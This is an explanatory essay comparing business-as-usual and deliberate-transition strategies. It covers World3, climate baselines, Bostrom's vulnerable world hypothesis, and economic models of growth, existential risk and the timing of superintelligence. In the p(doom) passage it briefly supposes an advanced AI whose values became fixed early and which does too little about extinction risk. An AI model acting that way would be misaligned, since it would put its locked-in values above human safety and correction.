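# Business as usual versus deliberate transition for a technologically powerful civilisation

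## The two kinds of scenario and how to compare them

A business-as-usual scenario is a projection in which a society's present institutions, policies and incentives continue, and people react to new problems as they do now. A deliberate transition strategy is a set of measures chosen to change how the society passes into a new technological condition. Governments and scientists have had to choose between the two over nuclear weapons, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, and genetic engineering. In 2026 they are arguing about the same choice for advanced artificial intelligence.

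Analysts who compare the two need a baseline, normally business as usual, which is the scenario with no new measures against which they judge a strategy. They also need a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened on the path that the society did not take. Both paths are guesswork when the decision is still ahead, but once it is in the past, one path is on record and only the other is guesswork, of varying quality. Levers are the means of steering, such as a moratorium, a cap, a trade measure, inspection, a subsidy or a new institution.

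### Forecast, scenario, recommendation

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a probability. A scenario is a claim about what follows if certain assumptions hold. A recommendation is a claim about what somebody ought to do, and it needs values as well as facts. If a hydrologist calculates that a town will run out of water in 2040 unless it digs new wells, her calculation is a scenario. It becomes a forecast only if she also expects the town to dig none, and it supports a recommendation to dig only if the water is worth more than the wells cost. People often confuse the three, usually by reading a scenario as a forecast.

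The phrase "as usual" is also ambiguous. It can mean that policy is frozen, with today's laws unchanged for the whole period, or that institutions keep reacting as they usually do, with new laws after accidents and new materials when prices rise. Suppose a town lies on a river that floods more each decade. If policy is frozen, the levee stays at its present height, but if the council reacts as usual, it raises the levee after every bad flood. A plan to move houses off the flood plain therefore looks much better against the frozen baseline than against the reactive one.

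The definition at the start uses the reactive reading, which is usually the more realistic of the two but not always the milder. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) describes how whalers made each shortage of whales worse by reacting as usual, with more power and better technology, and so wiped out one species after another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls one bleak version of the reactive baseline the "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning a world with weak preventive policing, weak global governance and people with widely varying motives.

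### What a society can steer

Bostrom also defines technological maturity as having nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is physically feasible. If research continues long enough, a civilisation may well reach maturity by any of several routes, because if one country neglects a technique, another is likely to find it. But the route can determine whether the civilisation survives that long, and whether it reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, is low and stays low.

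A civilisation can steer five features of its route. It can change the pace, as a drug regulator does when it slows the arrival of new medicines by requiring clinical trials. It can change the order, as a town does when it lays sewers before it lets builders put up houses. It can change the direction, for example with a tax on leaded petrol, which moves refiners towards a different product without slowing the motor industry. It can restrict access, for example by requiring a licence to buy explosives, without changing the explosives themselves. And it can change its institutions, for example by setting up a board that investigates every air crash and publishes the causes.

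Differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, mainly changes the order in which technologies arrive. It speeds up protective technologies and slows dangerous ones, so that protection comes first. The order could matter even if every technology eventually arrives. Suppose a dangerous technique will appear in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, and that each year without the defence carries a 1% risk of disaster. Over those ten years, the risk comes to about 9.6%. If a government can delay the danger by five years and bring the defence forward by five, both arrive in year 25 and the unprotected period disappears.

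It is hard to know which technology is which, because the same laboratory method may serve both attack and defence, and its inventors may guess wrong about both. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people understand its effects poorly. By the time they understand them well, factories, habits and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem cars would bring was dust from untarred roads.

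Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse once they knew more. A transition strategy therefore has to name its levers and also show either that decision-makers know enough to act at the chosen date or that they can undo the measure if they are wrong.

### A simple test

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the default path carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. A strategy has a 50% chance of succeeding, and success would cut the risk to 8%. The attempt also adds 3 percentage points of risk whether or not it succeeds (a ban might provoke a conflict, for example). The strategy therefore removes an expected 0.5 × (20 − 8) = 6 points of risk and adds 3, so total risk falls from 20% to 17%.

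Write *b* for the baseline risk, *s* for the risk under a working strategy, *q* for the chance that the strategy takes hold and *c* for the risk that it adds. The strategy lowers total risk when

*q* × (*b* − *s*) > *c*

The inequality is more useful than the answer because it shows how far off the estimates can be before the recommendation changes. With the other numbers unchanged, the strategy breaks even if its chance of taking hold is 25%, or if the baseline risk is 14%. An analyst who estimated the baseline risk at 20% when it was actually 12% would recommend a strategy that makes the world more dangerous.

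The test counts only catastrophes. It leaves out the benefits lost when a strategy delays a technology. If the technology would have produced medicines, for example, a ten-year delay means some people will die waiting for them. The test also leaves out who bears the losses. A halt to offshore drilling may protect a whole coast while one town loses its livelihood. A strategy that leaves its losers with nothing gives them a reason to break it, which lowers *q*.

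Of the test's omissions, correlated failure is the one that can overturn the result. The test treats the strategy's chance of taking hold as independent of the danger, but both may depend on the same thing. For example, states might be equally likely to trust or distrust each other, with a default risk of 10% if they trust each other and 30% if they don't. The average is still 20%. If the strategy takes hold only where states trust each other, and still removes three fifths of the risk, it cuts 10% to 4%. That is a gain of 6 points in half of all cases, or 3 points in expectation, which only offsets the strategy's 3-point downside. The strategy's advantage disappears even though the baseline, the chance of success and the proportional effect are unchanged.

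### World3: a computed comparison

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the first famous attempt to compute both paths. The Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, officials and businesspeople, had commissioned a study of the long-term prospects of industrial society, and Meadows and colleagues wrote up the results for general readers. Their computer model, World3, simulates the world as a single unit from 1900 to 2100.

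World3 consists of feedback loops, chains of cause and effect that return to their starting point. Two of them drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which goes into building further factories. If *P* is population and *K* is industrial capital, then each year

change in *P* = (birth rate − death rate) × *P*
change in *K* = (investment rate − depreciation rate) × *K*

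As long as the brackets stay positive, both quantities grow exponentially. Other feedback loops slow this growth. When food per person falls, mortality rises. Industry uses up nonrenewable resources, and as reserves shrink it must put more of its capital into extracting each additional tonne. Farms and factories produce pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests. Many of these effects are delayed, so population and capital can pass the level that the planet can support before these effects stop their growth.

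The team assumed no great change in human values or in how the world system had worked over the previous hundred years for its "standard run". In this run, industry grows until mines run low. Extraction then absorbs so much capital that investment no longer keeps up with depreciation. The industrial base collapses, and so do the farms that depend on it for fertiliser and machines. Population keeps rising for a while because of delays in the system, then falls as food and health care run short.

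Doubling the stock of resources hardly helps. If use grows by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at today's rate lasts about 60, and a 500-year supply lasts about 76. In the model, the extra years of growth lead to a pollution crisis instead. The team then tried one remedy after another.

| Run | Change to the assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | None | Collapse from resource depletion |
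| Doubled resources | Twice the resource stock | Collapse from pollution |
| Doubled resources with recycling | As above, with virgin resources per unit of output cut to a quarter from 1975 | Collapse from pollution |
| Constant population | Births equal deaths from 1975 | Fast growth of income, then resource depletion |
| Constant population and capital | Population fixed from 1975, capital from 1985 | No sudden collapse, but resource shortages eventually reduce output |
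| Stabilised world | Population fixed from 1975, capital from 1990, plus six further policies | Stable, with average income about three times the world average of the time |
| Gradual version, 1975 | The six policies, two-child families by choice, output per person held near its 1975 level | Stable, with more people and a lower standard of living |
| Gradual version, 2000 | The same policies, 25 years later | Overshoot, with resources severely depleted |

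The six further policies cover resource use, pollution, a shift from goods to services, food for everyone, soil care and longer-lasting equipment. No single measure was enough. The last two rows of the table differ only in starting date, and their comparison matters most for a deliberate transition. During the 25 years of delay, the simulated world consumes about as many resources as it would use in the 125 years from 1975 to 2100 with the early start. P2P Foundation's *Stabilized Run to Global Equilibrium*, a later summary, describes the late start as a plain failure.

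In the terms of the test above, though, Meadows and colleagues set *q* to 100% and *c* to zero. They acknowledged that they were setting aside political feasibility and that the model could not show how to reach the stable state. The model also represents only half of Collingridge's dilemma. It includes the full consequences of acting late, but its simulated planners in 1975 already know exactly which quantities to change and by how much, whereas real planners would have known far less.

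The runs are also not forecasts. The team deliberately left the vertical scales off its graphs and compared its aim to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down, but not when or where. It also acknowledged that calling one run "better" than another involves the modeller's values. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, takes this point further by looking for norms in the design of the twelve published runs.

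Economists objected to the baseline itself. Herrington (2021) recounts in *Update to Limits to Growth* that Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow criticised World3 for having no price mechanism. They argued that scarcity should raise prices, and that high prices should push firms towards substitutes. The dispute is about what "as usual" means. The model does include some reactions, such as food shortages drawing investment into farming, but the critics thought it left out the most important one. Herrington replies that the higher taxes on scarce resources that Solow expected have not come, and that fossil fuels still receive large subsidies. This answers the point about taxes but not the one about substitution, which needs no tax. She also reports that Jørgen Randers, one of the original team, later conceded that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed.

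### Fifty years of data

Herrington compared the 2004 version of World3 with observed data for ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. She used four scenarios: business as usual; business as usual with doubled resources; a "comprehensive technology" case with very fast innovation; and a stabilised world with policy changes from 2002. For each variable she counted which scenario fit the data most closely, and a tie counted for every scenario involved. Comprehensive technology had seven closest fits, doubled resources six, business as usual four and the stabilised world three. Two variables were inconclusive.

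A good fit during the period of growth is weak evidence for the declines that the leading scenarios show later in the century. Herrington herself points out that several scenarios barely diverge before 2020. For population, the three scenarios without new social policy fall 5 or 6% below the observed figure, and the stabilised world falls 11% below it. A plain extrapolation of past growth would have passed much of the same test.

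Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a program to vary 35 model parameters until it found no better match to data from the last 50 years. This reduced the total error by 18% compared with the business-as-usual run. The recalibrated model still produces a collapse, between 2024 and 2030, and resource depletion is again the cause. Pollution peaks only towards the end of the century.

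That date warrants caution. The recalibration worsened the fit for food, resources and human welfare, although the total fit improved. The average lifetime of industrial capital rose from 2 years to about 15, and the share of people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, an impossible value. When the search began from a doubled resource stock, it settled on a different stock with a slightly lower error, so the data do not determine the size of the stock, whose depletion brings on the collapse. Nebel and colleagues warn that nobody should rely on the timing of the peak, and that the model's relationships hold only for the period of growth.

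*A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026) is a newer attempt but even weaker evidence, as it is a guest post published on a blog in January 2026. According to another blogger's summary, *Limits to Growth Update*, Warm used motor vehicle production as a stand-in for industrial output and found a later and more gradual turn towards decline than in World3. One industry is a poor proxy for the world economy, since car production can flatten simply because buyers have enough cars.

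The data have not refuted World3's growth phase, but they have barely begun to test its projected collapse. The claim that delay narrows the options depends on whether the model's structure of exponential growth and slow feedback is accurate.

### When the baseline goes wrong

In climate research, a scenario built for another purpose came to be treated as the baseline. RCP8.5 is a pathway of greenhouse-gas concentrations that climate modellers use as an input. The number stands for 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100, which would take a very large expansion of coal burning. Its makers meant it as a high-emissions case, but scientific and popular writers widely described it as business as usual (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021).

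Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that realistic baselines lead to better policy. A strategy that holds warming to 2°C avoids three degrees of warming if the baseline is 5°C, but only one if it is 3°C. Using the higher baseline credits the strategy with reductions that cheaper solar power and existing laws would have brought anyway.

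Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected to the correction on the day the comment appeared. He contrasted the figure of about 3°C, which Hausfather had argued for a month earlier, with the range of 3 to 5°C usually cited from past reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, was content to drop the term "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but did not think this would change much. He has a point. Whatever its name, RCP8.5 is still useful to an engineer who wants to know how high a sea wall might have to be, but it is a mistake to use it to measure what a policy achieves.

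The IPCC's sixth assessment report, from 2021, replaced the older pathways with a set based on five accounts of how societies might develop. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set for the next round of international climate-model experiments. It has separate scenarios for high emissions and for the continuation of current policies, both of which RCP8.5 had come to represent. The designers judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 to be no longer plausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, existing climate policies and recent emissions trends. Their "high" scenario has lower emissions than RCP8.5 and assumes that countries roll back climate policy. The "medium" scenario assumes that current policies continue.

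## The vulnerable world argument and the economists' reply

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues for steering technology because a civilisation that keeps inventing under its present institutions may discover a technology it cannot survive. His argument concerns dangers that nobody has discovered yet, whereas climate modellers disagree about how large a known danger will become under current policies. In several economic models, by contrast, growth helps to pay for safety, and a civilisation that slows down may simply spend longer in danger.

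### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and he points out that people cannot uninvent a technology.

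Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have had to explain the danger to persuade his colleagues not to publish, and each explanation would have spread the secret. Other physicists would have made the discovery anyway. A government might have closed the physics departments and then, after the first cities were destroyed, confiscated glass and batteries and sent police to search homes for them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

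Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He sets the threshold well below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change, and he thinks the repeated destruction of whole regions would be enough.

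Bostrom says that condition has three features. The first is weak policing, which means states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The second is weak governance, which means the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. The third is a wide range of motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

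The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since people could change the condition. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The easy bomb is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a world of eight billion has 8,000 such people, each able to destroy a city alone. Destruction can be harder to carry out and still create a Type-1 vulnerability if each act does more harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

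A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower could hide missiles in submarines and use them to retaliate after an attack. He imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, warheads are easier to destroy on the ground and nobody can detect a launch in time. Whoever struck first would survive largely unharmed, so either side could start a war that neither wanted, out of fear of the other.

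In a Type-2b vulnerability, no single actor can do much damage, but many people have reasons to cause a little each. The example is "worse global warming". If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing might have heated the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

The last category, Type-0, covers accidents that even well-coordinated and well-meaning people would cause. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the scientists on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. But the Castle Bravo test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. A similar error in the earlier calculation could have ended all life.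 Bostrom considers the 1942 case an impure example, because the Americans might have gone ahead even if they had known of a 1% risk, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. That would make it a Type-2a problem. His clearer example is a particle-physics experiment that everyone judges to be safe but that converts the planet into "strange matter".

### Four ways to stabilise the world

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks the first two are insufficient.

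Bostrom thinks a complete halt to technological development is unrealistic, because people everywhere would have to stop inventing, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours selective restraint. For example, he would discourage research into cheaper uranium enrichment, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. He also supports differential technology development, but it can do no more than buy time if the defence is much harder to develop than the attack, and it fails if attack still has the advantage at technological maturity.

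Changing motives works badly against Type-1 dangers because even a tiny residual may be enough to cause disaster. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might remove only 5 or 10% of the risk, because nobody knows, even to the nearest power of ten, how many destructive people a new technology would require. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, between the present size of the residual and a thousandth of it, halving the residual averts disaster only when that number is more than half the present residual. The probability of that is about 10%. If the range runs down to a millionth, the probability is about 5%.

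Motives matter more in Type-2a cases, where a few governments decide. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In Type-2b cases, Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1% of income could tempt half the world's people into a harmful act. Doubling people's altruism, so that they resisted gains of up to 2%, would avert disaster only when the gain lay between 1% and 2%.

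The remaining options are extreme preventive policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is intentional) with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Strong global governance would mean an institution, or a dominant state, that could reliably prevent the worst conflicts and compel every country to meet a few vital obligations.

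| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nuclear bombs | Preventive policing, with global governance to make every state adopt it |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | Global governance |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | Global governance and ordinary enforcement, with closer surveillance in some cases |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment with a hidden danger | More caution by those who act first, provided others do not rush in after them |

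Bostrom concludes that policing and governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. He calls this a reason to strengthen both, but does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. For the near term he suggests much narrower measures, mostly in biotechnology: better tracking of materials and equipment, background checks in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored providers offer DNA synthesis as a service.

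Bostrom argues against waiting until a danger becomes visible. The superpowers agreed for decades that nuclear war was a real threat, yet achieved only limited disarmament. Surveillance on the scale he describes would take many years to build, whereas the warning might come only days or hours before an attack. As a compromise, he proposes building the system in advance and keeping it largely unused, although he admits that even a dormant system makes oppression more likely.

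### Objections

In terms of the simple test for transition strategies, Bostrom offers a reason to think the baseline risk *b* might be high. He does not estimate *q*, the chance that his remedies would take hold, or *c*, the risk they would add. The most serious risk in *c* is totalitarianism. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never permit an experiment that could reveal its faults. Such an outcome would be lock-in, in which institutions, values or power become fixed in a form that later generations cannot change.

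He has three replies. First, designers could divide control of the system among independent parties and show each official only the information that the task requires. Second, building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a cruder one from being built in a crisis. He expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Third, some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. The second reply is the most persuasive, but only if a crisis is coming. If the hypothesis is false, the dormant system adds danger without preventing any catastrophe.

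In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could guarantee present liberties while still detecting catastrophic threats. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious room for improvement. He offers a research programme but no working design.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that totalitarianism produces the people the surveillance is meant to catch. His model is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Bostrom's reasoning about powers of ten also limits the effect's importance, because if halving the residual removes little risk, doubling it should add little. The effect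 would have to multiply the residual many times over to change the risk much.

Ćirković also objects that the urn makes invention look random. He thinks researchers could map the "tech tree" and locate the black balls before anyone draws them, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car tend to fail. Bostrom partly anticipates this by suggesting that the balls be given textures that hint at their colours. Without such hints, differential technology development would make no sense. He also warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information. A detailed map of black balls would help the apocalyptic residual as well as governments.

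More optimistic critics might say that defences will keep up. Under what Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He offers fire as an example in the optimists' favour, since it is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Whether an invention is a black ball therefore depends on the defences around it. Bostrom accepts that an affordable defence can close a vulnerability, but he doubts that every attack has one, and there may be none against nuclear weapons. Nielsen also points out that markets supply too little safety, because much of it is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others.

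Nielsen also doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual sense. The invention of a cheap doomsday device would refute the friendly world hypothesis, but would not prove that such an invention was nearly inevitable. A thousand more years without disaster would not refute the vulnerable world hypothesis either, because further inventions would remain. He thinks evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and he counts fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics in its favour because their destructive power was hard to foresee. This is reasonable, but such evidence is far from giving a government a probability it could use in a calculation.

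### State risk and step risk

Even firmly believing the hypothesis would not settle how fast a civilisation should move, because only some dangers grow with time. A state risk accumulates for as long as people remain in a dangerous condition, such as living below an unstable slope. A step risk comes from a particular transition and does not depend on how long people take to reach it. The first nuclear test was a step risk because people feared that the explosion itself, not the years of preparation, would ignite the atmosphere. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) attributes the term "step risk" to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it transition risk.

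Suppose a civilisation can reach a safe condition in 50 years by a fast route or in 100 years by a slow one, and the state risk is 0.2% a year. The cumulative risk is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18.1%, over 100 years and 9.5% over 50. If there is no other danger, the fast route cuts the risk almost in half.

Now add a step risk at the end of the journey, and suppose that the slow route halves it.

| Step risk on the fast route | Total risk, fast route | Total risk, slow route |
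|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.6% | 22.2% |
| 40% | 45.7% | 34.5% |

The slow route is worse in the first case and better in the second. The two routes are equal when the fast route's step risk is about 17%. Two people who agree on every other number can therefore disagree about speed because they estimate the step's risk differently.

### How growth can buy safety

Economists have a formal reason to expect state risk to fall as societies grow richer. Rich people value extra consumption less than poor people do, but value their own lives at least as much. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two models, by Charles Jones in 2016 and Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2020, in which inventors can work on either ordinary products or safety. As society grows wealthier, it "pivots to safety", accepting slower growth in return for better odds of survival. In Jones's version,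 growth competes with safety for the same inventors but is not bad in itself.

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, applied the idea to the survival of civilisation. His model has a hazard rate, the chance of existential catastrophe in each period, which rises with total consumption and falls with total effort on safety. A simple function with these properties would give

growth of hazard = *a* × growth of consumption − *b* × growth of safety effort

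where *a* and *b* measure how strongly each affects the danger. Take both as 1 for illustration. While consumption grows by 3% a year and safety effort by 1%, the hazard rises by 2% a year. If society then pivots, so that consumption grows by 1% and safety effort by 4%, the hazard falls by 3% a year.

The resulting curve looks like an upside-down U. Economists call it an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may now be in a "time of perils" near the top of the curve, where it has the technology to destroy itself but is not rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety.

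The fall matters because a constant hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe almost certain, but a hazard that falls fast enough does not. If the hazard peaks at 0.3% a year and then declines by 3% a year, the total future hazard is 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1, which means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over the whole future. If it declines twice as fast, the chance is 4.9%. In this way, faster growth can make the next few decades more dangerous but the whole future safer, as Aschenbrenner found in his model.

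Aschenbrenner later extended the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give two reasons why a general acceleration of technology should lower total risk. A faster civilisation spends less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones, and it becomes rich enough to buy safety sooner. The first reason follows from the arithmetic of state risk. If people would otherwise spend 100 years at a level with a hazard of 0.2%, doubling the speed halves their exposure.

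Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on several conditions. They consider an acceleration that affects all sectors alike, and find that it typically raises risk only if policy fails in extreme ways or if the acceleration directly adds danger. A step risk that grows when people hurry would be one such danger. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) assume that some risky technology already exists, so standing still is not safe. The growth rate that minimises risk is then typically positive and may be high. Faster technological development raises consumption and lowers total risk until growth reaches that rate, after which higher consumption comes with higher risk.

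This is a good argument against stagnation, but a much weaker one for business as usual. The model has a planner who buys the safety that richer people want, whereas real-world safety is often a public good that somebody has to organise through taxes, regulation or a treaty. The Kuznets curve thus depends on deliberate policy, which the semi-anarchic default condition often lacks. The argument is also compatible with differential technology development, since it concerns accelerating all technologies at once.

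The philosopher David Thorstad questions the hazard function. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that it makes consumption the source of danger, when technology seems a more plausible source of the most worrying risks. If so, people could consume less without becoming much safer, and the model would give no strong reason to expect the risk to fall.

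*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a scenario in which the yearly risk of extinction never falls. Advanced AI has values that became fixed before anyone realised that consumption was raising this risk, so it may do too little about the danger. One version of the model makes the yearly hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth adds the same amount to the hazard each year. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% times the natural logarithm of consumption, which starts at 1. The risk over a century is then 9.5% with 2% growth and 18.1% with 4% growth. The faster economy still reaches any given level of consumption with less accumulated risk, but the hazard keeps rising because no level of consumption is safe.

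### How much risk growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI. His first model supposes that AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% for each year of use, but carries a chance δ of ending humanity in each of those years. It is best to keep using the AI until

*v* = *g* ÷ δ

where *v* is the value of one year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. It rises as people grow richer and have more to lose.

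How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption grows. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling consumption halves the value of another dollar. If γ is 2, the same doubling cuts that value to a quarter. If γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise a person's wellbeing past a fixed ceiling.

Suppose δ is 1% a year, so people should stop using the AI when *v* reaches 10. With γ = 1, they should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If δ is 2%, the threshold is 5, which *v* already exceeds, so they should not use the AI at all. Jones says that he made up both values of δ. The useful result is how much the answer varies with these assumptions, because no expert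 can reliably tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%.

His second model treats extinction as a step risk, meaning a single risk at the moment of adoption. The comparison path has 2% growth, 1% yearly mortality and no existential risk. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting if AI brings 10% growth and if it brings infinite consumption immediately.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
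|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because wellbeing soon approaches its ceiling. Longer life is worth a much larger risk, because it weighs deaths prevented against deaths risked and so avoids the falling value of consumption. Jones finds a γ of 1 or less unappealing, since it would justify any gamble for infinite consumption short of certain extinction. Much of the economic literature also uses values above 1.

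Caring more about the future can make his planner more or less cautious, depending on what happens to mortality. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if mortality halves. The planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives make that total much larger.

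Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, and their view could justify lower cut-offs. He also assumes that the comparison path is perfectly safe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject. He leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which he acknowledges could justify delay. Houlden added pauses to the model in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that some pauses were optimal after all.

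### Bostrom on timing

Seven years after his paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom (2026) considered when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now alive will die of ageing and disease if nothing changes, and superintelligence might cure both.

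His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching increases expected lifespan if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance of failure, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If success brought 60 more years instead of 1,400, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

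The model becomes more informative once waiting is possible. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of death before launch, *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch and *x* the current risk of failure. On Bostrom's assumptions, another short wait lengthens expected life only while safety research lowers *x*, per year, by more than

*m*₀ × (1 − *x*) − *m*₁

With his lifespans, *m*₀ is 2.5% and *m*₁ is about 0.07%. If the risk of failure is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 1.9 percentage points. If research lowers the risk by a fifth each year, the best date is a little over three years away, when the risk has fallen just below 10%.

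Bostrom finds a similar pattern over a wide range of assumptions. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Intermediate-to-slow progress justifies the longest delays. Discounting future years also favours waiting, if life after the launch is not much better than life before it. Under many assumptions, he would move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

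Bostrom arrives at these short delays largely because he considers only people who already exist, who may die of ordinary causes while they wait. Binder's model instead compares background existential risk with the step risk of superintelligence. As Bostrom summarises it, waiting is worthwhile until the proportional improvement in safety falls to the level of the background hazard. If that hazard is 0.2% a year and the risk of failure is 20%, another year needs to reduce the risk of failure by only 0.16 percentage points. That is a twelfth of what Bostrom's model requires, so the same rate of research could justify a much longer wait. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can in theory be best for future generations if they reduce existential risk.

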